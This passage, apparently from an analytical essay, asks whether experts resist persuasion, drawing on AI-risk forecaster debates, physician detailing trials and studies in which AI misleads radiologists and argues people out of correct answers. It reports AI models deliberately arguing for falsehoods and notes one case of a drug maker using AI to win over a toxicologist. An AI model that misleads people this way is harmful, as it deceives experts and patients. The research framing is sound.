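Perhaps the forecasters had run out of new information. A conspiracy believer may never have heard a patient answer about the detail they find suspicious, whereas someone who has studied a debate for weeks has heard most of the answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) offers some support for this. It reports surveys of an audience before and after an event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, who argues that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, gave a talk, then Greg Kestin put counterarguments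 to him and the audience asked questions. The event lasted about an hour, and 89 people answered both surveys.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate of the risk | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

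One further person had heard nothing about the subject before.

This comes unusually close to testing one persuader on both newcomers and specialists, since everyone heard the same words in the same room. The typical estimate beforehand was around 50 percent and did not vary significantly with familiarity, so the people who knew more were not noticeably more skeptical at the start. Their smaller movement therefore seems to come from familiarity rather than disbelief. Most studies of skeptics can't separate the two.

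The evidence is thin. Only two of the ten self-described experts changed their answers, the study had no control group, and the speaker helped write it. The audience had also chosen to attend an event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The steady decline across the three larger groups is more convincing than any result for the experts.

However, a lack of new information can't fully explain the result of the follow-up with forecasters. The organizers gave the skeptics a great deal to read and then arranged weeks of discussion with specialists. Some of what the skeptics read and heard must have been new to them, but it had almost no effect on their median forecast. They did not consider what the worried group offered to be strong evidence.

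That points toward the second explanation, background assumptions. Suppose an argument for catastrophe has five steps. Someone who gives each step a 90 percent chance, provided the earlier ones hold, gets 59 percent for the whole argument, while someone who gives each step 50 percent gets 3 percent. They may understand the argument equally well, and a clearer explanation will not bring their estimates closer. The worried participants also rejected this way of calculating the risk, because they thought survival, too, would require many things to go right.

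The subject matter made such differences more important. Existing evidence can largely settle whether aircraft trails contain mind-altering chemicals. Nobody can look up whether AI will destroy humanity by 2100, so people have to rely on their general views about how the world changes. Conspiracy believers and forecasters differ in what they know, but the experiments also tested them on very different questions. Testing the forecasters on a factual mistake, or the conspiracy believers on a long-range prediction, would help to separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of the question.

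A third possibility is that the forecasters seemed immovable only because their opponents were human. AI has since beaten champion debaters at persuading the public, and the worried participants were not champion debaters. The researchers chose them for their ability to present their views clearly and work well with others, and the project asked both sides to understand the disagreement rather than win it. A current model might find the one consideration a given skeptic had overlooked. It could also keep answering objections for 80 hours, more than twice as long as the median worried participant spent on the project.

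But AI's lead over the debaters disappeared when the AI had to write as slowly and briefly as they did, and eight weeks gives human persuaders time to make as many claims as they want. The skeptics also asked for demonstrations, which a more fluent persuader can't supply by talking. This explanation is probably the weakest of the three, though only an experiment in which a current model argues with superforecasters could rule it out.

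Both groups said they would find it very informative if their own peers changed their minds about AI risk, which is one sign that influence depended on something other than argument. Rosenberg and colleagues think a trusted colleague's change of mind is informative mostly because it suggests that surprising new evidence has appeared. A persuader might therefore do better to convince one respected skeptic than to argue with all eleven, which fits the view that trust limits influence more than skill does.

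### When refusing to move is rational

Well-informed people should not be expected to change their minds when they hear a familiar argument again, because they have already taken it into account. The skeptics' steadiness is therefore not necessarily stubbornness. *Deliberation and confidence change* argues that people can even rationally become more confident after a discussion if they expected objections and none came up. Forecasters on either side who spent weeks with capable opponents and heard nothing stronger than they had anticipated could have reasoned this way.

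A low forecast also limits how often its holder should expect to be persuaded. Someone who thinks the risk is 0.1 percent can't consistently expect more than a 10 percent chance of ever raising that estimate to 1 percent or higher, because a 10 percent chance of a 1 percent risk already amounts to 0.1 percent. Rosenberg and colleagues make this point to explain why no event by 2030 seemed likely to change the skeptics' views much.

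Both groups of forecasters may have reasoned well from different starting assumptions, though at least one group must be badly wrong about the risk. This is consistent with a theorem by Robert Aumann, which shows that two ideally rational people can't disagree if they start from the same assumptions, know each other's final estimates and know each other to be rational. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the requirement of identical starting assumptions is doubtful in practice. The forecasters clearly did not meet it.

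Even so, neither group was clearly justified in ignoring the other. If someone with an equally good record disagrees with you by a factor of 200, that is some evidence that you have made a mistake. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* applied this to the worried side, arguing that if a long argument fails to persuade a group of good forecasters, that is a strong sign it isn't good enough. The same reasoning gives the skeptics a reason to doubt themselves, although a good record on short-term questions may be only weak evidence of who is right about 2100.

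A persuader may fail to convince a knowledgeable skeptic because the claim is false or the evidence is too weak, rather than because the persuader lacks skill. This resistance is valuable, since participants in the conspiracy experiments who readily gave up a false belief when AI gave them good evidence would probably have adopted one almost as readily when AI gave them bad evidence. A study that compares how well the same persuader does with the public and with experts would have to use claims of similar merit, or it would measure the quality of the case along with the persuader's skill.

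### Skeptics who are experts

Superforecasters are skilled at forecasting, but they are not strictly experts on the subjects they forecast. One of the skeptics described working on a question about computing costs as "operating completely outside of my area of expertise". Only two of the eleven skeptics were subject specialists, too few to show how skeptical experts respond to persuasion.

Working in AI doesn't guarantee knowledge of this debate either. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding shutdown. The idea is central to many arguments about AI risk. An AI engineer who has never heard of it might respond as a newcomer would, unlike a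 superforecaster who has debated it for weeks. Prior knowledge of the particular argument may predict a person's resistance better than their job title does.

Academic disputes provide a larger group of skeptical experts. In an adversarial collaboration, scholars with opposing theories design and carry out research together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had done this whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34 percent reported a change, 24 percent reported none, and 41 percent gave more complicated answers. Even with new experimental results to discuss, which the AI forecasters lacked, the scholars rarely abandoned their original theory, but many came to see more precisely when it held and when their opponent's did.

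## Physicians visited in person and physicians sent the same message by mail

Physicians are experts on drugs, and their prescriptions leave a record, so researchers can check whether a persuader changed what physicians do without relying on what they say they think. Jerry Avorn and Stephen Soumerai of Harvard Medical School used such records in a randomized trial to test one message in two forms, a mailing alone and the same mailing followed by visits. Their trial, published in 1983 in the *New England Journal of Medicine* as *Improving Drug-Therapy Decisions through Educational Outreach*, is probably still the clearest comparison of mass and one-on-one persuasion of experts.

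### The 1983 trial

The 435 physicians practiced in Arkansas, New Hampshire, Vermont and Washington, D.C., and treated patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance program for people with low incomes. Avorn and Soumerai used a year of Medicaid claims to find physicians who prescribed moderate or large amounts of at least one of three kinds of drug. Propoxyphene, sold as Darvon, was a weak painkiller that people could abuse. Physicians prescribed vasodilators for senile dementia and leg pain, but the drugs did not work for either. Cephalexin was an effective antibiotic but was expensive and overused.

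*Improving Drug Prescribing in Primary Care* (Soumerai, McLaughlin and Avorn, 1989) compares three groups of physicians. The control group got nothing. A second group of 132 physicians got only printed material, mostly color brochures that the researchers called "un-advertisements". These used large headlines, graphs and clinical research data to recommend better or cheaper treatments. The third group got the printed material and two visits from one of seven clinical pharmacists with doctorates. Of those offered a visit, 92 percent accepted.

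Over the next nine months, the visited physicians reduced their prescribing of the three kinds of drug by 14 percent compared with the control group (p = 0.0001). Physicians who got only the mail reduced it by 4 percent, which was not statistically significant.

A p-value of 0.0001 puts the estimate about 3.9 standard errors from zero, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the reduction from the visits is roughly 7 to 21 percent. If the estimate for the mailing was about as precise, the mailing could have reduced prescribing by as much as 11 percent or increased it by as much as 3 percent. By the same reasoning, the interval for the 10-point gap between the two groups is roughly 3 to 17 points. The visits very likely added something to the mail, but the trial was too small to show how much.

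More training did not seem to make physicians harder to persuade in person. *Predictors of physician prescribing change in an educational experiment* (1987), a further analysis of the trial, found that the effect of the visits hardly depended on a physician's age, specialty or board certification, which requires passing a specialty examination. This is a weak test of whether knowledge helps people resist persuasion, because practicing physicians differ from one another in medical knowledge much less than they differ from laypeople.

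### What happened in a visit

The method came from the drug industry, which calls sales visits to physicians "detailing." "Academic detailing" is the noncommercial version. In *Principles of Educational Outreach ('Academic Detailing') to Improve Clinical Decision Making*, Soumerai and Avorn (1990) describe interviewing and filming former sales representatives to learn how they worked.

The pharmacist started by asking why the physician used the drug. Some physicians didn't know how poorly propoxyphene's benefits compared with its risks, and the facts helped them. Others knew the pharmacology but still prescribed this weak drug because patients demanded it. More data wouldn't have helped them, so the program gave them a pamphlet for their patients, with a space where the physician could prescribe exercise.

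The visitors drew credibility from the medical school's name, their references to respected journals and the fact that they had nothing to sell. They also presented both sides of disputed questions, because a knowledgeable person will think of the counterarguments anyway. In a later campaign at a teaching hospital, physicians preferred the antibiotic tobramycin to gentamicin because they believed a marketing claim that it was easier on the kidneys. The educators raised this objection themselves and brought studies that found no meaningful difference.

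Then the pharmacist asked for a specific change, such as aspirin instead of propoxyphene, or short walks instead of vasodilators. At the second visit, the pharmacist asked how patients had reacted, praised progress and helped with any problems. In *Effectiveness of educational outreach visits compared with usual guideline dissemination*, Pinto, Heleno and colleagues (2018) tested a more recent version in Portugal that fit a similar sequence into 15 to 20 minutes. The visitor asked open questions, gave a few key messages, invited objections and answered them, and encouraged the physician to commit to a change.

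Soumerai and Avorn advise repeating a few points, since a busy physician will not remember many. This is nearly the opposite of what worked best for AI models with the public, which was making as many factual claims as possible. The analysis of the 1983 trial gives their advice some support. A second visit roughly doubled the effect, but the total time a physician spent with the pharmacist made no difference. Physicians who made time for a second visit may have been more receptive to begin with, so the doubling may not be entirely due to the visit.

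### Later trials of visits and mail

Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, has examined both methods. *Educational outreach visits* (2007) covers 69 randomized trials with more than 15,000 health professionals. In the main comparison, visits improved compliance with the recommended practice by a median of 5.6 percentage points, with the middle half of results between 3 and 9. For prescribing alone, the median was 4.8. *Printed educational materials for healthcare professional practice and patient health*, a 2020 review by Giguère and colleagues, found a median improvement of 4 points from print, with the middle half of results between 1 and 9.

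These medians come from different trials, which gave different advice to different professionals, so the small difference between them doesn't measure what a visit adds over a brochure. The medians are also absolute changes, whereas the 14 percent in the 1983 trial is relative. If a physician gives a drug to 30 percent of patients with some complaint, a 14 percent reduction lowers that share by about 4 percentage points.

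Trials that compare visits directly with written material are more informative. William Schaffner and colleagues ran one in Tennessee at about the same time as the Harvard trial, but compared regions instead of randomly assigning physicians. *Academic Detailing Interventions and Evidence-Based Prescribing* (Rome, Dancel and colleagues, 2025) lists later trials by Martin Eccles and colleagues in Britain and by Naughton and colleagues in Ireland.

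| Trial | Aim of the visits | Written comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avorn and Soumerai, four US areas | Less use of three kinds of drug | Same brochures by mail | 14% reduction with visits, 4% with mail |
| Schaffner and colleagues, Tennessee | Fewer unsuitable antibiotics | Same brochure by mail | 54% fewer prescriptions after visits by physicians, no detectable effect of mail |
| Eccles and colleagues, Britain | More cost-effective antidepressants | Mailed guidelines | No difference |
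| Naughton and colleagues, Ireland (two reports) | Fewer antibiotics, more preventive heart drugs | Mailed report on the practice's own prescribing | No significant difference |
| Pinto and colleagues, Portugal | Cheaper or safer choices among three classes of drug | Guidelines on a government website | No significant difference |

Visits did better in the early trials but not in the later ones. Chance may be part of the reason, but the comparison groups also differed. Irish physicians without a visit still got a report on their own prescribing, which is much more relevant to them than a general brochure. In Portugal, the prescribing software also included the guidelines. Pinto and colleagues planned their trial to detect a difference of 5 percentage points, about the typical effect of visits in the Cochrane review, so they could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Avorn and Soumerai also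 chose physicians who prescribed a lot of the drugs in question, whereas the Portuguese trial took volunteers.

Across the 36 most reliable studies in the review by Rome and colleagues, academic detailing changed prescribing by a median of 4.0 percentage points. The results are not especially favorable to the method, although Avorn co-wrote the review. Detailing alone, without measures such as computer reminders or feedback on prescribing, produced a significant change in only 10 of 29 outcomes. Meetings with individual physicians succeeded for 69 percent of outcomes, compared with 42 percent for other formats, which included group meetings. Their median effect was also larger, at 6.8 points compared with 3.0, but that difference could be due to chance.

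Written material can work well when it deals with a physician's own decisions. In *Changing Prescribing Practices Through Individual Continuing Education*, specialists in drug treatment looked for problems in 200 prescriptions from each of 94 physicians. One group of 41 then received written packets about the problems in their own prescribing. These physicians changed their prescribing in line with the recommendations 30 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for physicians who got no feedback.

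The packets pointed to specific decisions the physician had made and could reconsider, unlike the personal details that barely helped AI models persuade the public. This suggests that good research beforehand could provide part of what a visitor gains by asking questions. But information about a physician's prescribing doesn't seem to be enough without advice. Soumerai and colleagues reviewed four studies in which physicians received lists of their patients' medications without explicit suggestions, and found essentially no effect on prescribing.

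Mass messages have also changed medical practice on a large scale. After Swedish authorities warned physicians by letter that the painkiller dipyrone could cause a dangerous blood disorder, spending on the drug fell by 60 percent. Journals and the general press also covered the danger, so the letters explain only part of the drop. In the United States, a similar campaign against propoxyphene did not reduce refills of the drug or deaths from it. Patients wanted propoxyphene, which may be why the campaign had so little effect.

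### Sales visits by drug companies

Drug companies have sent representatives to physicians for more than a century, and the representative usually knows less medicine than the physician. Soumerai and Avorn report that the job had no standard requirement for a science background, and that many representatives had none. In a European survey, representatives received an average of about 14 weeks of training before starting work, divided between sales techniques and basic medicine. The average visit lasted perhaps 5 to 8 minutes. Even so, American companies in the early 1980s employed about one representative for every ten office-based physicians and spent at least $5,000 per physician each year on these visits.

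Drug companies presumably wouldn't spend so much on sales visits if they didn't work, but direct evidence is harder to get. *Association between physicians' interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices*, a 2017 review, covers eight studies of these visits. Five linked the visits to more frequent, worse or costlier prescribing, or to earlier awareness of the promoted drugs, and the other three had mixed results. But representatives choose to visit physicians who prescribe a lot, so some of these associations could exist even if the visits had no effect.

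*Association Between Academic Medical Center Pharmaceutical Detailing Policies and Physician Prescribing* (Larkin and colleagues, 2017) avoids much of this problem by examining what happened when hospitals restricted the visits. It compared 2,126 physicians at 19 academic medical centers, which are hospitals linked to medical schools, with a control group of 24,593 similar physicians elsewhere. Before the restrictions, the average promoted drug had 19.3 percent of the prescriptions in its class. Afterward, its share fell by 1.67 percentage points compared with the control group (95 percent confidence interval 1.18 to 2.18), or 8.7 percent of its earlier share.

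According to Carnegie Mellon University, the full effect of sales visits may be larger, because no center banned them completely. But *Mapping the Influence of Commercial Detailing on Prescribing Decisions*, a 2026 review, connects the fall in prescribing to bans on gifts and free samples as well as to restricted access, so fewer visits may explain only part of it. The review calls the link between policy and prescribing causal. Larkin was more careful, saying in Relias Media's *Does Detailing Change Prescribing Behavior?* that the study "cannot definitively prove" a causal link.

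One weakness of the academic trials is that their message was true, so a physician who looked up vasodilators after a visit would have found that the literature supported what the visitor had said. The sales evidence helps here because representatives have often given a slanted account, and physicians have believed much of it. Soumerai and Avorn cite a survey of randomly chosen primary care physicians whose beliefs about several drugs were closer to the companies' messages than to the scientific evidence, even where the two differed markedly.

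But drug representatives usually ask for little. A physician who switches from one acceptable drug to a similar one gives up almost nothing and may get free samples. Success at this is poor evidence that a representative could persuade a toxicologist who considers a drug dangerous to approve it.

### A separate skill or a stronger delivery

Random assignment in the 1983 trial isolates the effect of adding two visits to a mailing, but it can't show which part of a visit mattered. The pharmacist answered questions, but also took up the physician's time, got their full attention and repeated the main points. Many people also find it awkward to ignore a polite visitor who will return in a few weeks to ask how things went.

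Differences in attention could explain the whole gap between visits and mail. In Tennessee, only about a third of physicians seemed to have kept the brochure. Suppose that a third of the physicians in the Harvard trial read their mail, and that reading it worked as well as talking to a pharmacist. Since 92 percent accepted a visit, the effect on those visited was about 15 percent. The mailing would then have had a third of that effect, or 5 percent, which is close to the 4 percent observed. In the British experiments with AI, where people were paid to read the written message, conversation had a much smaller relative advantage, as one would expect if attention matters this much.

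The 5 percent figure shows only that attention could by itself explain the difference. Perhaps nearly all the physicians read the brochures and most were unconvinced until someone answered their objections. Researchers could test this by having a visitor sit with physicians while they read the brochure but decline to discuss it.

Some of the physicians may not have needed convincing. Soumerai and colleagues describe a clinic where the staff had agreed on when to treat strep throat but failed to treat more than 10 percent of the patients who needed it. Computer reminders cut that rate to about 3 percent, but it rose again as soon as the reminders stopped. The staff already believed in the treatment and had overlooked patients. A visit can also work as a reminder, so a change in prescribing doesn't prove that the physician changed their mind.

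Who delivered the message seems to have mattered in Tennessee. Visits by experienced physicians clearly reduced the use of unsuitable antibiotics, while visits by a pharmacist with the same brochure had mixed results. This fits the view that experts are influenced mainly by people they trust, but Schaffner's team sent only one pharmacist, a recent graduate, who may have been worse at the job for other reasons. Visits didn't always work even when the visitor was a senior physician. After one visited heavy prescribers of the tranquilizer diazepam, their overall prescribing fell no faster than that of physicians who weren't visited.

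These results look more like the effect of a stronger delivery of the same message than evidence of a separate skill. The Harvard pharmacists were mostly junior faculty, and about two days of formal training were enough to prepare them. They watched videotapes of a former sales representative trying to persuade Avorn, who played a hostile, an indifferent and a receptive physician, and then practiced on each other. Seven pharmacists would be unlikely to learn to persuade experts in person so quickly if it took a rare talent. They already knew pharmacology, which presumably made it easier to answer objections, but the success of sales representatives suggests that a visitor can manage with much less knowledge of it.

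The trials show that failing to persuade experts by mail is weak evidence that they would reject the same argument in person. The trials can't show whether the same people are good at persuading both by mail and in person, because nobody compared the pharmacists' skill at visiting with their skill at writing brochures.

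## Physicians given wrong advice by AI

The pharmacists who visited physicians gave advice that the evidence supported, but an AI model can produce equally fluent arguments for a false diagnosis and a true one. Researchers have therefore planted errors in AI advice to physicians about their own field, to see whether expertise keeps them from accepting the errors.

A physician can accept an AI's wrong answer by deferring to it or by losing an argument with it. Physicians who defer assume the tool is probably right and adopt its answer without much checking, which researchers call automation bias. In an argument, the physician has already worked out an answer and gives it up after the AI disputes it. Someone who wants a skeptical toxicologist to approve a drug has to win an argument, but nearly all the studies of physicians measured deference.

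### A trial with physicians trained to question AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial by Qazi and colleagues, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. They should have been hard to mislead, because all of them had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients, using the usual medical references and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70 percent of participants consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician.

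Three physicians then scored the answers without knowing which group they came from. The score covered the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| Outcome | Sound advice | Errors in half the cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

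These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half the advice in the second group was sound. If those physicians did as well as the others on the three cases without errors, their top diagnosis was right in about 62 percent of the cases with errors, a drop of 29 percentage points, or 37 using the adjusted difference. If the errors affected only the 70 percent who consulted the chatbot, a wrong recommendation lowered their chance of being right by roughly 41 to 52 points.

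However, the trial compared wrong advice with sound advice and had no group working without advice, so it can't separate the harm done by errors from the loss of good help. If these physicians would have diagnosed 75 percent of the patients correctly alone, for example, sound advice raised that figure by about 15 points and wrong advice lowered it by about 13. All the physicians took the course, so the trial also can't show whether the 20 hours of training helped somewhat, but the training clearly did not make them immune to wrong advice.

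The physicians could choose whether to use the chatbot, which makes the trial more realistic than one that puts AI advice on every screen. Physicians presumably consult a tool most when they are unsure, which is when their own knowledge gives them the least basis for rejecting its answer.

### Wrong advice before and after a radiologist's own reading

Research on this question has usually studied radiologists. Thomas Dratsch of University Hospital Cologne and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestions used BI-RADS, the standard scale for grading breast findings, and some were wrong. RSNA (2023), the radiological society that published the study, reported that wrong suggestions could seriously impair radiologists at every level of expertise. Inside Precision Medicine quotes Dratsch as surprised that even very experienced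 radiologists were misled, though less than their junior colleagues.

Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan came closer to separating deference from a change of mind. In their 2026 experiment, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, with at least a month between sessions. They worked first alone, then with AI recommendations, then with recommendations and heatmaps of the areas the AI had relied on. The researchers secretly shifted 30 percent of the recommendations by one BI-RADS category. In half of these cases, the radiologists saw the AI's recommendation before deciding. In the other half, they recorded their own reading first and could revise it after seeing the recommendation.

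| Cases with a wrong recommendation | Followed the AI when they saw it first | Gave up a correct reading when they saw it second |
|---|---|---|
| All radiologists, no heatmap | 36.1% | 33.9% |
| Least experienced, no heatmap | 41.7% | 38.3% |
| Most experienced, no heatmap | 30.0% | 28.3% |
| All radiologists, with heatmap | 17.8% | 17.2% |

Reaching the right answer first did little or nothing to protect the radiologists from the AI's wrong advice. The difference between 36.1 and 33.9 percent is only four readings out of 180, although by a rough calculation a benefit of up to about 12 percentage points could have gone undetected. The researchers suggest having radiologists record an unaided reading before they see the AI's, which is sensible for other reasons but has little support in their results.

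The AI gave a category and no reasons, so this was not the same as losing an argument. Two competent radiologists might also differ by one category, and deferring to a second opinion on a borderline case can be reasonable. Nobody tested whether radiologists would give up a reading they were sure of when the AI was off by three categories.

Experience helped somewhat. But each experience group had two people, and in the AI-first cases the gap between the most and least experienced groups was seven readings out of 60. One person's habits could easily have produced that gap.

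The heatmaps cut both kinds of error by about half, but the radiologists saw them only in the last session, after they had already used the AI once and may have grown warier of it. The heatmaps may also have revealed the errors. If they showed what the AI had originally responded to, they would not have matched the category the researchers had substituted. An AI that made a real mistake would produce a heatmap consistent with that mistake.

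An AI can also mislead radiologists without giving them a reason to change their minds. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a 2026 study in which the median radiologist found 71 percent of cancers unaided but 39 percent when the AI had missed them. Eye tracking showed that the radiologists looked less often and for less time at cancers the AI had missed. The test set was small, with 14 such misses among 60 mammograms (Hall 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*). But if the radiologists hardly looked at a cancer, they had little chance to use their knowledge of what cancer looks like. In McGuire's terms, the AI reduced their reception of the evidence and did not have to overcome their resistance to an argument.

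### Persuasive reasons for a wrong diagnosis

Jiyoung Song and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital studied how readers use an AI's diagnoses when it gives written reasons for them. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases from X-rays and other scans. RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap* explains that they worked alone in the first session and with one of two models in the second, when they chose among several diagnoses with the model's reasons in front of them. GPT-5, working from radiologists' written descriptions, was right 76 percent of the time, and GPT-4o, working from the images, was right 27 percent.

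Better-written reasons made readers less likely to reject a correct suggestion and more likely to accept a wrong one (odds ratio 1.71). Readers with more expertise (odds ratio 0.54) or more confidence (0.80) were less likely to accept a wrong suggestion.

An odds ratio is a factor that multiplies the odds, as the strength of evidence does in Bayes' rule. Suppose 0.54 compares a more expert reader with a less expert one, and the less expert reader accepts half of all wrong suggestions. That reader's odds of accepting are 0.5 / 0.5 = 1. The expert's odds are 0.54, which is a probability of

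0.54 / (1 + 0.54) ≈ 35%

So expertise nearly halves the odds, but it prevents only about three in ten errors. The table repeats the calculation for other starting points. It also shows the effect of better reasons, assuming 1.71 applies to each extra point on the researchers' five-point rating scale.

| Less expert reader | More expert reader | Less expert, reasons one point better | More expert, reasons one point better |
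|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12% | 30% | 19% |
| 50% | 35% | 63% | 48% |
| 80% | 68% | 87% | 79% |

On these assumptions, one extra point of quality almost cancels the advantage of expertise, and two more than cancel it. RT Medical greatly overstates the difference when it writes that specialists resist well-written but wrong explanations while others go along with them.

In one case, a 50-year-old woman's chest wall mass was a solitary fibrous tumor of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. The model suggested synovial sarcoma, a different tumor, and supported this with a description of the scan that scored 4 out of 5. Four of the five readers accepted the wrong diagnosis. In another case, three readers who had been wrong were persuaded by good reasons to switch to the correct diagnosis, a fungal infection.

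The readers had already diagnosed each case alone, so accepting a wrong suggestion sometimes meant giving up a correct answer. At other times the reader was already wrong, and accepting the suggestion either replaced one error with another or left the same error in place. The cases came from a teaching collection, so they were probably harder than a hospital's daily work. Ten readers are too few to establish how much expertise protects specialists in general. Still, writing plausible explanations, a skill chatbots use on the public, seems to have worked on physicians too.

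Explanations don't always make wrong advice more persuasive. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports a randomized experiment with 101 American radiologists, averaging 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 real cases in their own words. Some had no AI support, and the rest got GPT-4's advice in one of three forms: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or detailed step-by-step reasoning. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports that the step-by-step reasoning helped most, while the lists made radiologists more likely to follow wrong advice.

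A likely reason is that detailed reasoning gives a specialist many more specific statements to check against the scan than a one-line justification does. If so, a persuader would do better to show an expert every step when the claim is true and to give only a smooth summary when it is false.

### Resisting everything is not good judgment

An expert can avoid wrong advice by recognizing it or by distrusting all advice from machines. A 2026 essay summarized by Medical Economics describes algorithm aversion, a tendency to override algorithms even after learning they are more accurate. Roughly three quarters of studies on the subject found it, and it is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians.

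Suppose one physician accepts 90 percent of correct suggestions and 50 percent of wrong ones, while another accepts 50 percent of correct suggestions and 10 percent of wrong ones. The second looks much safer in a study where researchers plant errors. But both accept correct suggestions 40 percentage points more often than wrong ones, so they are equally good at telling the two apart. The second is harder to persuade of anything, including what is true and important.

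In the chest study, expertise was also associated with what the researchers called adequate interaction with the model (odds ratio 2.06), which suggests that the experts were not just stubborn. Stubbornness could still explain some of this, because the weaker model was wrong nearly three times in four, so ignoring it was usually right. AuntMinnie's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers, but experts not so much* reports a study of brain scans in which help from a language model improved expert neuroradiologists' accuracy only marginally. These experts may have had few errors to correct, or may have dismissed good suggestions.

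In the mammogram studies, radiologists had the opposite problem and trusted the AI too much. Both findings can be true, because people's attitudes to a tool depend on how it has performed, how it fits into their work and how sure they are about the case.

### Participants argued out of a correct answer

The experiments by Jones and colleagues provide more evidence about losing an argument, though the participants were not professionals. In the first three, psychology undergraduates answered 30 two-choice puzzles, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than a scale model of the Earth would be, and then discussed five of them with an AI model.

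The third experiment ended with the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95 percent on average. Some students discussed it for up to five minutes with an AI that always argued for the wrong answer, and others only saw a message stating that the wrong answer was correct. Accepting the bare message is almost pure deference, so comparing the two groups suggests how much argument adds. The table shows how many students gave up their correct answer.

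| Earlier experience with the AI | Bare message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Always right, students learned the answers | 25% | 67% |
| Always wrong, students learned the answers | 6% | 21% |
| Always right, no feedback | 19% | 38% |
| Always wrong, no feedback | 16% | 48% |

The 48 percent therefore measures how often people abandoned a correct, confidently held answer for an AI that had been wrong every time before. The difference between 38 and 48 percent could be due to chance, so a consistently wrong AI was probably no more persuasive than a consistently right one. Overall, conversation persuaded 42 percent of students, compared with 17 percent for the message alone.

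This suggests that studies of deference could understate how much AI can change an expert's opinion. The radiologists in Milan abandoned a third of their readings in favor of those of an AI that gave no reasons, and an AI that answered their objections might have changed even more.

But a confident answer to a quiz question differs from a considered professional view. Jones and colleagues report that 45 percent of the answers given with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong. Many students who answered correctly may have had only a vague reason and no reply when the AI produced a calculation. They also had no financial incentive to be right, whereas a radiologist who misses a cancer may harm a patient and face a lawsuit.

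In the fourth experiment, with American adults recruited online, GPT-5 persuaded people in 63 percent of the conversations in which it argued against a correct answer. Human participants given the same task succeeded in 33 percent. The humans were amateurs who often knew no more than the people they were arguing with, and they did worst when defending claims they thought were false. A chatbot apparently doesn't have this difficulty, which may give it a particular advantage over humans when the claim is false.

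### Expertise, careful thinking and feedback

Jones and colleagues asked participants to rate their own expertise in physics, logic and probability. People who rated themselves higher answered slightly more questions correctly, but they were no better at resisting the AI. Need for cognition, a psychologist's term for how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, did predict resistance. The AI succeeded about 4 percentage points less often with people who scored one standard deviation higher on this trait.

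The result for expertise is weak evidence about professionals, because only 3 percent of the ratings were "advanced", and a student's "advanced" knowledge of physics is far below a physicist's. Self-ratings did predict resistance in the *Annie, Are You Okay?* experiment described earlier. But its 240 participants were ranking pharmaceutical stocks, and there was no correct ranking, so someone who followed the AI wasn't necessarily making a mistake. The studies of radiologists are better evidence that real expertise protects people somewhat, as issue knowledge seemed to do in the political contests.

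Need for cognition may matter among specialists too. Someone who knows enough to spot a mistake still has to make the effort to look for it, and the radiologists who looked less at the cancers the AI had missed evidently made less effort. A bored expert late in the day may be easier to mislead than a curious amateur, though no study has compared them.

Feedback mattered much more than either trait. It lowered the consistently wrong AI's success in conversation by 27 percentage points, several times the difference associated with need for cognition. Medical training provides some feedback, but it may come too late to help with a particular tool. A radiologist who misses a cancer on a mammogram may not find out until the next screening, after accepting the AI's suggestions on thousands of other patients.

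People without feedback noticed some of the errors. When students disagreed with the AI in the earlier rounds of the third experiment, it persuaded them 81 percent of the time if it argued for the truth and 48 percent if it argued for a falsehood. But resisting several false arguments did not make them more skeptical in the final round. A specialist who catches an AI in one error might therefore lose less trust in it than one would expect, unless something confirms the error. A toxicologist can often get that confirmation by looking up the answer, which students in these experiments were not allowed to do.

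People may keep following an AI even after noticing that it is unreliable. In the first experiment, participants rated the consistently wrong model 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but it still persuaded them on 61 percent of the final questions, which they had been unsure about. They also couldn't tell whether it was making honest mistakes or had been told to mislead them.

Physicians defer to a diagnostic tool partly because they assume it is trying to help. A toxicologist who knows that the drug's manufacturer supplied the AI has no reason to assume this, and can take a week to check its claims with colleagues. Physicians' rates of deference therefore probably overstate how often AI could persuade someone that wary, but they may also understate it, since most of the tools tested on physicians could not reply to an objection. Because these biases work in opposite directions, the mammogram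 study's figure of about one third is not a usable estimate of how often AI could argue a specialist out of a considered view.

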